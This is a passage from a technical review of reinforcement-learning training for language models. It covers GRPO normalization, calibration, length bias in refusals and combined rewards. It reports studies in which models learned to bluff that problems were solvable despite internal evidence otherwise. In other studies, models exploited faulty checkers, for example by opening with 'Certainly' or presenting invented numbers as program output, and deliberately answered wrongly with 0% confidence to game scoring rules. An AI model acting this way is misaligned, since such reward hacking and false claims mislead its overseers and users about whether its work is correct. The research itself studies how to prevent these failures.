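A model that outputs "derivable" for every problem might have lost the ability to distinguish the two kinds of problem. To test this, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activations, on the two-level model before reinforcement learning. They then applied the probe unchanged to ten collapsed models.

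Given a random derivable problem and a random underivable one, the probe still scored the derivable one higher 92% to 99% of the time. But the scores of underivable problems had shifted toward the derivable side, so the probe's original cutoff misclassified 55% to 98% of them as derivable. In runs that ended honest, the same cutoff classified 91% to 99.6% of problems correctly.

So training changed what the models reported without erasing the distinction. This supports calling the result bluffing, meaning a false claim made despite contrary information inside the model, but it doesn't show that the models used that information when they answered. Supervised training had already taught them the distinction, and 100 to 160 steps at a low learning rate may have been too few to remove it.

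### Restoring the division

All of these training runs used mean-centered advantages. In an appendix, Bottman and Oblomkov calculate the effect of also dividing by the group's standard deviation. For the two-level Datalog model and groups of eight, the threshold would move from $pr=b$ to about $r=b$, or $pr/b=0.77$. Training would then favor honest attempts as soon as a valid one earned slightly more reward than a bluff.

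Groups in which every attempt succeeds cause the shift, because dividing by the group's standard deviation gives them far more weight than their small reward differences would suggest. Suppose a group contains one bluff, which earns $b=0.6$, and seven successful attempts, which each earn $r=0.62$. The bluff's mean-centered advantage is only −0.0175, but after the division it is −2.65. If one of the seven attempts fails instead, the bluff's divided advantage is only +0.29.

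Once bluffs dominate, the division also makes training favor attempting whenever the success rate exceeds 50%, for any $r$ above $b$, as with rare answers under a heavy error penalty. Here that favors honesty, but only in theory, because nobody trained these models with the division.

### Checkers that accept wrong answers

A reward scheme that credits bluffs builds in a common problem, a checker that accepts wrong answers. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) models a checker that makes random errors. The checker accepts right answers at the true positive rate (TPR) and wrong ones at the false positive rate (FPR). The difference $J=\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}$ is how much more reward a right answer gets on average than a wrong one. Dividing by the standard deviation of rewards changes the size of this advantage but not its sign, so accuracy should rise if $J$ is positive and fall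 if it is negative.

They tested this with original GRPO on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model learning to write Python, with five runs per setting. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems.

| $J$ | False positives | False negatives | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
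| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

The sign of $J$ clearly matters. Rad and colleagues also argue that noise with a positive $J$ slows learning without changing the final accuracy, but their runs ended too early to show this. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reports that the accuracy gap persisted for two smaller Qwen models on GSM8K, even with many more responses per question.

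At the same $J$ of 0.3, false positives did somewhat more harm than false negatives. The theory doesn't explain this well, since it predicts faster late-stage learning when all errors are false positives. Dividing by the spread of the rewards may explain it early on, because when few answers are right, a checker that makes only false negatives produces a smaller spread and so a larger normalized push.

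A positive $J$ also isn't enough to teach a model when to abstain. If an answer is right with probability $p$, the checker accepts it with probability $\text{FPR}+Jp$. Under a ternary reward, answering pays better than abstaining only if this exceeds Chow's threshold $\tau$, which means

$$p>\frac{\tau-\text{FPR}}{J}$$

With $\tau=0.5$, a checker that accepts every right answer and half of the wrong ones lowers the required accuracy to 0%. The model can still learn better answers because $J$ is 0.5, but guessing is at least as good as abstaining on every question. With $\tau=0.9$, a checker that accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones raises the required accuracy to 100%, so even a model that is always right gains nothing by answering instead of abstaining.

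### Errors that follow a pattern

Real checkers tend to repeat the same mistakes, so a model can learn to exploit them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added random and consistent errors to a checker for decimal arithmetic and trained two models with DAPO. Random errors and consistent false negatives mostly delayed learning, while consistent false positives sometimes stopped it early or reversed it.

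In one test, the checker accepted any response containing the word "Certainly." The models learned to open with that word, kept mostly sound reasoning and stopped improving. When the required word was "python," they wrote Python-like code followed by an output block containing an arbitrary number, and accuracy fell almost to zero. Rewarding the word also reinforced the habit that came with it, in this case presenting an invented result as program output.

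Egashira and colleagues found that the damage depended on how common the rewarded behavior was at the start of training and whether it usually occurred alongside right answers. The checker's overall error rate was a poor predictor of the damage. A checker that accepted answers slightly off in one direction did more harm than one that accepted them in both directions, even though it accepted fewer wrong answers. Using a perfect checker on every tenth step largely fixed the runs that had stopped improving, but the collapsing runs needed it on every second step.

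Ordinary flaws in tests may be less dangerous. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model with GRPO on 250 tasks, using either the original tests (about three per task) or a larger set (about 105 per task). After 400 steps and five runs each, the difference on held-out tasks was only 0.2 points, with an upper bound of 0.75, even though training rewarded solutions that passed only the original tests and about 48% of these were actually wrong.

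The share of such false positives didn't grow during training. In the largest category, the 55 wrong programs Zhang examined were all different, so training had no common trick to reinforce. By contrast, a bluff like "correct" is a single word that earns reward on every prompt of its kind. That difference could explain why the code models in *Honesty Is a Race* collapsed within 30 steps while Zhang's didn't, though the two experiments differ in many other ways.

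Repeated mistakes also undermine the comparison within a group. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, scored nearly 25,000 groups of eight mathematics answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Checker errors within a group had a correlation of 0.53. By a standard formula, eight responses then carry about as much information about the checker's errors as 1.7 independent ones:

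$$\frac{8}{1+7\times0.53}\approx1.7$$

Suppose a group has seven right answers and one abstention, and the checker rejects 10% of right answers. If the rejections were independent, the checker would reject all seven in about one in ten million groups. If all seven used the same notation and the checker accepted or rejected them together, it would reject all seven in one group in ten. With a ternary reward and division by the group's standard deviation, the abstention would then get an advantage of +2.65, and training would discourage the seven right answers.

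The measured correlation is an upper estimate of this problem, because some of it may come from differences in difficulty between prompts. Xin also found that switching between four rule-based checkers changed the sign of any advantage in at most 0.83% of groups. Xin didn't train a model to see what effect the errors had.

A rising reward doesn't show whether a model is improving or exploiting the checker. In the Datalog runs below the threshold, bluffing earned more reward than trying, so reward could rise as honesty fell. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove that the information available during training is generally not enough to detect the wrong answers that a checker accepts. They propose auditing some responses for actual correctness and using the results to correct the update. In their experiments, which included a language model, this reduced accepted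 errors and increased the share of correct answers.

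## Stated confidence and why normalization inflates it

Besides guessing, abstaining or bluffing, an unsure model can output a probability that its answer is right, or a probability for an event that nobody can predict with certainty. Training can directly reward the accuracy of these probabilities, but dividing by the group's standard deviation makes it reward extreme probabilities instead.

### Scoring a stated probability

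Let $p$ be the true chance of an event and $q$ the chance the model states. A scoring rule sets the reward for $q$ once the outcome is known. The rule is proper if stating $q=p$ earns the highest average reward.

The log score gives $\log q$ if the event happens and $\log(1-q)$ if it doesn't. The Brier score, with a minus sign so that higher is better, gives $-(1-q)^2$ if the event happens and $-q^2$ if it doesn't. Its average is

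$$-p(1-p)-(q-p)^2$$

For an event with a 70% chance, stating 70% gives an average Brier score of −0.21, and stating 90% gives −0.25. The log score penalizes confident mistakes more. Stating 99% for an event that doesn't happen gives −4.6, compared with −0.98 under the Brier score.

Some reasonable-looking rewards are not proper. Suppose the model earns $q$ if the event happens and $1-q$ if it doesn't. For the 70% event, the average reward is $0.3+0.4q$, which is highest at $q=1$. This linear reward teaches a model to say 100% about anything more likely than not.

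The ten-bin measure of miscalibration from earlier is the expected calibration error (ECE). An ECE of 0.1 means stated probabilities miss the observed frequencies by 10 percentage points on average. A model that gave every event the same probability, equal to the overall frequency, would have an ECE of 0, so researchers often report AUROC as well. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened got a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen one that didn't. Guessing gives 0.5.

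### Overconfidence in two experiments

Bereket and Leskovec trained models to predict yes-or-no outcomes that are partly random, using the log score as the reward. The first task had 10,000 synthetic questions in 20 categories, and each category had its own rate of "yes" answers. A minimal model chose one of 99 probabilities for each category. In the second task, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model predicted whether turning down one gene would strongly change a given pattern of gene activity in cells.

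| Method | Synthetic ECE | Synthetic accuracy | Gene task ECE | Gene task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 75% | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 75% | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 75% | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 75% | 0.038 | 67% |

On the synthetic data, the GRPO model ended up predicting 1% for every category with a true rate below half and 99% for every category above it. If the true rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, that behavior gives an ECE of about 0.24, which matches the measured value. In the gene task, a model that always predicted 1% or 99% and was right 67% of the time would have an ECE of 0.32, so the real model came close to this behavior.

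Accuracy doesn't reflect the overconfidence, but AUROC fell under GRPO, from 0.82 to 0.75 on the synthetic data and from 0.72 to 0.69 in the gene task. Changing the clipping limits on the synthetic data made almost no difference.

The gene result probably overstates the effect a careful developer would see. Bereket and Leskovec evaluated GRPO at the step that was best for the other methods, to see where its predictions would end up. GRPO's reward on validation data had started to drop much earlier, so a developer choosing the best checkpoint would have picked an earlier one.

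### Why the division favors extreme predictions

All responses in a group predict the same event, so they are all scored against the same outcome. Suppose the event has a 70% chance of happening, and four of the eight responses give 88% while the other four give 92%. Both predictions are too high, so training should favor 88%.

Under the log score, the responses that give 92% score 0.022 above the group's mean if the event happens and 0.203 below it if it doesn't. Their mean-centered advantage therefore averages 0.7 × 0.022 − 0.3 × 0.203 ≈ −0.045, so training makes them less likely.

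The group's standard deviation is also 0.022 if the event happens and 0.203 if it doesn't. After the division, the responses that say 92% get +1 when the event happens and −1 when it doesn't, an average of 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, so training now makes the worse prediction more likely. Rewards vary about nine times as much when the event doesn't happen, so normalization divides the penalty for overconfidence by a number about nine times as large as the one it uses for the gain.

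The same thing happens whenever the predictions lie close together. Suppose that they cluster around $q$ with a standard deviation of $s$, and take a response that lies a small distance $d$ above their mean. Under the log score, its reward is about $d/q$ above average if the event happens and $d/(1-q)$ below average if it doesn't. The standard deviation of the rewards is $s/q$ or $s/(1-q)$. The average advantage is then

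$$\text{mean-centered:}\quad p\,\frac{d}{q}-(1-p)\,\frac{d}{1-q}=\frac{p-q}{q(1-q)}\,d$$

$$\text{divided:}\quad p\,\frac{d}{s}-(1-p)\,\frac{d}{s}=(2p-1)\,\frac{d}{s}$$

The mean-centered push is zero when the model states the true chance $p$, but the divided push has the same sign whatever confidence the model currently states. It therefore moves the stated confidence past $p$, toward 100% if $p$ is above half and toward 0% if it is below. With the Brier score, the mean-centered push is $2(p-q)d$ and the divided push is again $(2p-1)d/s$. The division therefore makes both proper rules act like the improper linear reward.

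This approximation holds only when the predictions lie much closer to each other than to 0% or 100%, and it ignores the tiny constant in the denominator. Bereket and Leskovec also estimated the advantages for more widely spread predictions of an event with a 70% chance. The division did little harm when predictions covered the whole scale evenly. It began to favor overconfidence once predictions gathered around the truth, and the bias grew as the predictions became more extreme.

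*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to questions with several possible outcomes. It proves that in large groups, the division pushes the model toward distorted probabilities. Each one is the outcome's true chance divided by the spread of rewards under that outcome, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

For a yes-or-no event with clustered predictions, the target odds equal the true odds times the model's current stated odds. If the true chance is 70% and the model's stated probability is also 70%, the target is 84%. Once the stated probability reaches 84%, the target rises to 93%, and then to 97%. Ye and colleagues note that the distortion can also flatten probabilities or shift them between outcomes, depending on the spreads.

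### Evidence from forecasting real events

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) reported the problem in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, three months before Bereket and Leskovec's paper. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model with the Brier score on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. With original GRPO, 39.3% of the model's predictions were in the bottom or top tenth of the scale, compared with 7.9% without the division by the standard deviation.

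An extreme prediction can be correct, so this count alone doesn't establish miscalibration. But the GRPO model also gave 0% to events that were merely unlikely. Without the division, however, some responses contained gibberish or switched between English and Chinese, so Turtel and colleagues added separate penalties to reduce this.

The closest replication is *AlphaBet*, in which Ye and colleagues trained a much larger model, GLM-4.5-Air (106 billion parameters), to search news articles and forecast events. They compared runs with and without the division, under both the log score and the Brier score. With the division, forecasts got steadily worse on both scores during training, while accuracy stayed about the same. Most of the decline came from poorer calibration, in the form of overconfidence. So the finding holds beyond small models and yes-or-no questions, even though the theory allows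 distortions other than overconfidence.

Without the division, the choice of scoring rule matters again. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model with each of five proper scoring rules, using mean-centered advantages and groups of eight. The model's ECE fell from 0.110 before training to 0.043 with the log score, 0.057 with the Brier score and 0.095 with Beta(8,8), which gives most weight to predictions near 50%.

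The formulas above suggest a reason. At a stated confidence of 5%, the log score corrects a given error about ten times as strongly as the Brier score, but at 50% only twice as strongly. Beta(8,8) corrects errors more than 1,000 times more strongly at 50% than at 10%, so it barely changes predictions near 0% or 100%. The main comparison used one run per rule, so the small gap between the log and Brier scores could be noise.

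### Rewarding confidence alongside an answer

A forecaster can't change the event, but a model that answers a question and then states its confidence can change whether the answer is right. If the Brier score is the only reward, the model can exploit this. A model that is right 30% of the time and states 30% confidence earns −0.21 on average, but it earns 0 if it deliberately gives a wrong answer and states 0% confidence.

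More generally, a calibrated model earns an average reward of $-p(1-p)$, where $p$ is its chance of being right. This reward is lowest at $p = 50\%$, so on questions that the model gets right less than half the time, it can earn more by getting them right even less often.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close the loophole by adding 1 to the Brier score for a right answer. A calibrated model then scores $p-p(1-p)=p^2$ on average, which always rises with accuracy. The same bonus doesn't close the loophole for the log score. A calibrated model with a 20% chance of being right would average 0.20 − 0.50 = −0.30, less than the 0 it would get for a deliberate mistake with 0% confidence.

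They used this reward, which they call RLCR, to train one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on HotpotQA, whose factual questions require combining several passages, and another on mathematics. The table compares these two models with models trained only for correctness. It also includes a separate language model trained to judge whether the correctness-only model's answers are right.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | ECE on six other datasets | Math accuracy | Math ECE |
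|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 | 56.1% | 0.39 |
| Correctness-only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 | 72.9% | 0.26 |
| Correctness-only, separate judge | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.24 | 72.9% | 0.10 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 72.7% | 0.10 |

The model trained on HotpotQA with a correctness-only reward appears to have stated confidence near 100% on every answer, since its ECE of 0.37 equals its error rate. Damani and colleagues say that ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration, and it did on the six other datasets. On HotpotQA the ECE fell, but only because more of the confident answers were right.

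RLCR improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from the reward, because prompting the correctness-only model to analyze its uncertainty lowered its HotpotQA ECE only to 0.34, while the RLCR model reached 0.09 even without that analysis. On unfamiliar tasks, however, its confidence was off by 21 percentage points on average. In mathematics, the separate judge was better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67.

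Damani and colleagues used groups of 32. They left out the division by standard deviation, as Turtel and colleagues did in their 2025 forecasting paper, because they thought this might help with extreme miscalibration. They report no run with the division, so their results don't measure its effect on stated confidence.

### The division when each response has its own outcome

When a model states confidence in its own answers, one response in a group may be right and another wrong, so the earlier derivation, which assumes a shared outcome, doesn't apply directly. In a large group, the standard deviation is nearly the same whether a single response is right or wrong, so dividing by it mostly rescales the reward. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* estimates the remaining bias to be on the order of $1/G$, where $G$ is the group size, and still recommends dropping the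 division.

In small groups the bias can be severe. If a model is right 90% of the time, 43% of groups of eight contain only right answers. Rewards within such a group differ only because of the stated confidence. If half the responses say 88% and half say 92%, normalization gives the more confident ones an advantage of +1 and the others −1.

If exactly one of the eight answers is wrong, it gets about −2.65 whether its stated confidence is 88% or 92%, because a lower reward for that answer also raises the group's standard deviation. Under Damani and colleagues' reward, a right answer with 92% confidence still gets about 0.01 more than one with 88%. Overconfidence brings a noticeable penalty only in groups with at least two mistakes, and the penalty is small. If two answers are wrong, one with 92% confidence gets about 0.09 less than one with 88%. The groups with no mistakes therefore have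 the most influence, and they push stated confidence toward 100%. Similarly, a model that is usually wrong gets pushed toward 0%. In groups of 32, only 3% would contain no mistakes, so the bias should be much smaller. These effects follow from the formula, and the experiments above don't test them.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) uses GRPO to train agents to estimate their chance of completing a task, and checks each estimate against the outcome of that attempt. The reward can include a bonus for confidence near 50%, which keeps estimates from collapsing to 0% or 100% but makes them somewhat worse at ranking attempts.

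### Abstaining only after training

Che and colleagues use confidence reports to keep the model from learning to abstain from every question. During training, the model answers every question and reports a confidence $c$. The developer applies Chow's threshold only at deployment, withholding answers whose reported confidence falls below it.

Because the model can't abstain during training, every response contains an answer that can be marked right or wrong. The push toward a calibrated report is $2(p-c)$, where $p$ is the probability that the answer is right and $c$ is the reported confidence, and it doesn't fade as $c$ approaches 0. A developer can also change the penalty for errors later by moving the confidence threshold for answering, without training the model to follow confidence targets in prompts.

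The reward is $\alpha$ for a right answer plus the Brier score. For a calibrated model, raising the accuracy $p$ changes the average reward at a rate of $\alpha-1+2p$. With $\alpha=0$, this rate is negative when accuracy is below 50%, which creates the loophole that rewards worse answers. With $\alpha=1$, as in RLCR, the rate is $2p$. This is near zero on questions the model almost always gets wrong, so it has little incentive to improve on them. Che and colleagues therefore recommend an $\alpha$ above 1 and use 2.

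They first tested the idea in a simulation with a penalty of 4.5 for wrong answers. In the most favorable case, the best possible policy answered 47% of questions. The version with confidence reports answered 44% and got 97% of the best possible score, while the version that could abstain during training answered none.

The reward has to keep varying with reported confidence below the threshold. In a simulation where the reward was constant below a threshold of 0.75, the reported confidence got stuck at 0.7499.

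They then used RLOO again to train Qwen models on the same mixture of hard and easy questions that had caused the collapse. In three runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share of easy questions on which the report cleared the threshold of 0.82 rose from 47% to between 78% and 81%. Accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the squared error of the reports fell from 0.27 to 0.22. In a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the share that cleared the threshold rose from 42% to 98%. Final accuracy in that run was 94%, and the squared error was 0.05.

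The models clearly kept answering, but the squared errors are weaker evidence than they look. A model that stated its average accuracy as its confidence on every question would have a squared error of about 0.22 at 69% accuracy and 0.05 at 94%. If the accuracy and error figures cover the same questions, the models' stated confidence did hardly better than that, so it doesn't establish that they could tell which of their answers were wrong.

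The confidence also came from a linear readout, a simple formula trained on the model's internal state, rather than from the model's own words. The readout calculated confidence from the prompt alone, so it couldn't reflect a slip in a particular answer. Che and colleagues name this readout as the main limit on their results and say that confidence stated in words remains untested in their setup. They also cite evidence that stated confidence depends more on how committed a model is to an answer than on whether the answer is right. Damani and colleagues' models stated their confidence in words, but the experiments used those numbers to measure calibration and to weight votes between answers, not to decide when to abstain.

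## Length normalization and short refusals

All the tokens in a response share one advantage, but in the original GRPO their effect on the update also depends on the response's length. The objective averages over the tokens in each response before it averages over the group, so each token's weight is the advantage divided by the number of tokens in the response. This matters for refusals and abstentions because they are usually much shorter than answers.

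### The weight of one token

Suppose a group contains a 20-token refusal and a 1,000-token answer, with advantages of equal size. Each token of the refusal then gets 50 times the weight of each token of the answer. The table gives the weight per token for advantages of +1 and −1.

| Response | Rewarded | Punished |
|---|---|---|
| 20-token refusal | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| 1,000-token answer | +0.001 | −0.001 |

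The update therefore strongly raises or lowers the probability of the refusal's wording, and barely discourages any single token of a bad long answer. Both responses have the same total weight, but most of the answer's weight falls on tokens that come after the model has decided to answer. The model usually makes that decision in the first few words ("I can't" or "Sure"), where each refusal token has 50 times the weight of an answer token.

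*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* describes the same asymmetry for right and wrong answers. Short answers gain more per token than long ones when they are right and lose more per token when they are wrong, so training favors brevity in right answers and length in wrong ones.

If length and correctness are unrelated on a prompt, these two pressures cancel on average, because a group's advantages sum to zero. They stop canceling partway through a response, once the text so far makes success more or less likely than the group's average. After a mistake, for example, length normalization favors a long continuation over a short one.

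### Why wrong answers grow longer

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* found that wrong answers were much shorter under Dr. GRPO than under GRPO. Under GRPO, responses also kept getting longer after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO, which divides by a constant such as the maximum response length, limited this growth. An increase in response length is therefore weak evidence that a model is learning to reason better.

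The bias also appears in implementations of PPO. The paper examined five open-source ones and found that all of them divide by response length, although PPO's formula doesn't.

However, Dr. GRPO also drops the division by standard deviation, and that division can lengthen responses by itself, so the experiment with Dr. GRPO can't show how much of the change came from removing length normalization. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) found that responses grew faster and stayed longer with the division. The same growth appeared when training used only negative advantages, but not when it used only positive ones.

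*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) also found that wrong answers tended to be longer than right ones in a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with GRPO's averaging. But the same happened with another method, DRPO, so this result doesn't establish the cause either.

*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues, 2025) disputes the explanation based on length normalization. The paper points out that a longer response also has more terms in the sum, so dividing by length doesn't shrink its total. This is true, but each token in a longer response still gets less weight.

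In their own explanation, a negative advantage makes the model less likely to produce the token that ends a response at that point, and a positive one makes it more likely. This happens with or without length normalization. But every group that produces an update has both positive and negative advantages, so in a small step the effects should roughly cancel unless stopping early is related to the reward.

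### Other ways to average

The next table compares the averaging rules on the same refusal and answer, again with advantages of equal size.

| Method | Refusal token's weight compared with answer token's | Refusal's share of total weight |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 50 times | 50% |
| GSPO | 50 times | 50% |
| DAPO | equal | 2% |
| Constant divisor (Dr. GRPO) | equal | 2% |

*DAPO* divides the loss by the number of tokens in the whole group. Its developers wanted to discourage very long responses, which often contained gibberish and repetition that GRPO barely penalized. The change raised the AIME score only from 41% to 42%, but they report that it made training more stable.

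However, short responses lose influence, as *HISPO* (2026) points out. *Balanced Aggregation* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that DAPO's rule weights the rewarded and the punished responses by their average lengths. If the refusal is right and the answer is wrong, 98% of the update therefore discourages the answer's tokens and 2% reinforces the refusal.

Neither rule was better for both models. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, DAPO's averaging reached a slightly higher peak accuracy. On a 1.7-billion-parameter model, GRPO's averaging ended 1.2 points higher with one training set and 2.7 points higher with another. The paper's alternative averages over tokens separately for positive and negative advantages, then weights the two averages by the number of responses. It had the best final accuracy in three of four comparisons. But if all refusals have one length, all answers have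 another, and the reward depends only on whether a response is a refusal or an answer, this method gives exactly the same weights as GRPO.

GSPO takes the ratio of the whole response's probabilities, but it still normalizes for length by raising that ratio to the power of one over the response's length. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* shows that the gradient has the same one-over-length factor as GRPO's. The paper's fix, LUSPO, multiplies each response's contribution by its length, which gives every token equal weight.

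In the paper's experiments, a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model's responses became steadily shorter when it was trained with GSPO and longer with GRPO. The paper attributes the difference to GSPO's clipping, which removes more of the negative advantages, so the pressure toward short correct answers dominates. The decline also depended on the training data, since adding harder mathematics problems prevented it. Two text models trained with LUSPO gave responses 1.5 and 1.6 times as long as they did with GSPO, and their accuracy on AIME 2024 was 2.9 and 6.9 points higher.

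### What this implies for refusals

None of these experiments measured refusals, hedging or abstention. The effects described here follow from arithmetic alone.

Suppose that the first token decides whether the model refuses, and that it refuses with probability $q$. A sampled refusal moves this choice in proportion to $1-q$, and a sampled answer moves it in proportion to $q$. If refusals have $L_R$ tokens and answers $L_A$, the push from a group is proportional to

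$$\frac{1-q}{L_R}+\frac{q}{L_A}$$

With lengths of 20 and 1,000, this part of the formula is 0.048 when the model refuses 5% of the time and 0.0035 when it refuses 95% of the time. The rest of the formula is the same whether one in eight responses in a group is a refusal or seven in eight are. Length normalization therefore makes the push about 14 times as strong when refusals are rare as when they are common.

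On harmful prompts, training would quickly make occasional refusals frequent but would be slow to remove the last compliant answers. On harmless prompts, it would quickly remove occasional refusals but would be slow to correct a model that refuses nearly every time.

With a constant divisor, the push is equally strong at 5% and 95%. DAPO's rule reverses the imbalance, because a group of seven refusals and one answer has 1,140 tokens, while a group of one refusal and seven answers has 7,020. The push is then about six times as strong when refusals are common. (If the code divides by the number of tokens in the whole batch instead, this difference disappears within a batch.)

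Length also affects which kind of refusal the model keeps using. Fatemi and colleagues prove that when two responses have the same positive advantage, the first token of the shorter one is generally reinforced more strongly. If a grader accepts both a 20-token refusal and a 200-token refusal that gives a reason, the opening of the short one gets ten times the weight. On harmless prompts, where both refusals are wrong, the short one loses probability faster, so the long one is more likely to remain.

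Under a correctness-only reward, the abstention and the wrong answers all have an advantage of −0.58 in the group with two right answers, five wrong ones and one "I don't know". If the abstention has 20 tokens and the wrong answers 1,000, length normalization gives each token −0.029 in the abstention and −0.0006 in a wrong answer, which would make the hallucination tax worse. Under a ternary reward with λ = 1, the abstention in this group has a positive advantage, and its short length strengthens the push toward abstaining.

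Hedging is a milder case. A 20-token caveat lowers the weight of each token by only 2% in a 1,000-token answer, but by two thirds in a 10-token answer. The lower weight weakens both the penalty on each token of a wrong answer and the reinforcement of each token of a right one. These effects cancel on average unless hedged answers are right more or less often than plain ones.

The 50-to-1 ratio applies to models that respond without reasoning first. If a model writes 300 tokens of reasoning before either response, the ratio falls to about four to one, and the decision to refuse may come anywhere in that reasoning. The ratio also doesn't apply to versions of GRPO that don't divide by length, such as DeepSeek-R1's.

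### Rewarding shorter answers

Developers often want shorter reasoning because it costs less. Fatemi and colleagues shortened responses without including length in the reward. They used PPO to train two reasoning models on eight mathematics problems that the models could sometimes solve. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's average response length fell from 6,848 to 3,119 tokens. Its accuracy dropped by one to three points on the three mathematics benchmarks but rose by 12.5 points on science questions.

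One team of researchers chose PPO because GRPO stops learning from the reward once every response in a group scores the same. When they ran GRPO on four problems that the model never solved, some outputs shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. They suggest this happened because shorter responses had a smaller KL penalty. That explanation is incomplete, because a model that still matches the reference model has no penalty at any length.

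A more direct approach is to subtract a penalty for each token. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, using GRPO on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Before training, the model solved 88.8% of the problems in a MATH test set and used 5,553 tokens on average. After 1,200 steps with a length penalty on every response, right or wrong, it solved 68.0% and used 561 tokens on average.

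Lee and colleagues blame the penalty on wrong answers. If every answer in a group is wrong, the rewards differ only by length, and the division by standard deviation gives even tiny differences a full-sized update. (They say the advantages then grow without limit, but their own formula for two responses always gives a size of 1.)

The other tests are less convincing. Three runs combined a bonus for short right answers with a small penalty on wrong ones, and all three collapsed. But the printed formula penalizes short wrong answers more than long ones, which contradicts the explanation in the text. One of the two runs with the bonus alone also collapsed, so the bonus may have caused some of the failures.

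*The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* (Yu, 2026) provides better evidence for the role of dividing by the standard deviation. A similar penalty shrank outputs to between 1 and 18 tokens when training included this division, but not when training left it out.

Lee and colleagues' remedy, ACOER, gives a bonus for brevity only to correct answers. It measures length against a recent average and reduces the bonus when accuracy drops. The model trained this way solved 88.4% of the test problems using 2,134 tokens on average, although accuracy on the hardest ones fell from 78.4% to 74.6%.

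A length penalty could also teach a model to abstain for the wrong reason. In a group with seven long wrong answers and a 20-token "I don't know", the abstention would get an advantage of +2.65 just for being short, however small the penalty. A made-up answer of 20 tokens in its place would get the same advantage, so the penalty wouldn't favor honesty. Under ACOER, the abstention and the wrong answers would all score the same, and the group would produce no update.

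## Several rewards added into one score

A length penalty is an example of a second reward added to the main one. A developer training a model for values often scores safety, truthfulness, tone and format separately, multiplies each score by a weight and trains on the sum. The developer chooses the weights to reflect how much each quality matters, but dividing by the group's standard deviation can override them.

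### A tone bonus among eight refusals

Suppose all eight responses to a harmful request refuse, so each earns 1 for safety. Four of them also earn a bonus of 0.02 for a considerate tone. The mean reward is 1.01 and the standard deviation is 0.01, so the considerate refusals get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1. A group of four right and four wrong answers would get the same advantages, although the rewards in that group differ by 1 instead of 0.02.

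Cutting the bonus to 0.002 doesn't change the normalized advantages, because the standard deviation also shrinks to a tenth. With mean-centering alone, the advantages are ±0.01 with the original bonus and ±0.001 with the smaller one, compared with ±0.5 for the right and wrong answers.

When safety scores differ within a group, the small weight limits the bonus's effect. If four responses refuse, four comply, and half of each kind earn the 0.02 bonus, a considerate refusal gets an advantage of +1.02 and a plain one gets +0.98. The gap is 0.04, compared with 2 in the group where every response refuses.

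Tone therefore has more influence as the model gets better at refusing, since more of its groups tie on safety. This may do little harm as long as the considerate refusals are still refusals. It is more worrying when all eight responses in a group comply. Such a group would produce no update without the bonus, but the bonus makes training reinforce the most considerate compliant response at full strength.

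### Illusory advantages from graded scores

A reward model can cause the same problem without a separate bonus if it gives similar responses nearly equal scores. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) call the result an "illusory advantage" in *Pref-GRPO*. They trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev on scores from reward models. With one reward model the images became oversaturated, and with another they turned unnaturally dark while their scores kept rising. Adding a second score to the first reduced the oversaturation but didn't remove it.

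Their remedy is to compare the images in a group two at a time and use each image's share of wins as its reward. On their benchmark, the untrained generator scored 61.3. The best version trained on ordinary scores reached 63.6, and the version trained on win rates reached 69.5.

Small differences can still produce large advantages when images are scored by win rate. If eight images have a strict order, their win rates run from 0 to 1 in equal steps, no matter how similar the images are. The method helps only if the comparisons rank near-ties more reliably than the scores do. Its judging model also differed from the one used in the comparison runs, so part of the gain may come from a better judge.

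A language model that grades several qualities at once may also add noise by weighing them differently each time. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, had language models grade travel plans for groups of two to eight people. They reworded each plan without changing its content and had one judge report the weight it gave each traveler. With eight travelers, changes in those weights shifted a plan's score by an average of 14% of a standard deviation.

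They conclude that such shifts can reverse the sign of an advantage. But their standard deviation measures the spread between rewordings of one plan, not between different plans in a training group. A reversal is therefore plausible only for responses of nearly equal quality, where dividing by the group's standard deviation also magnifies noise the most.

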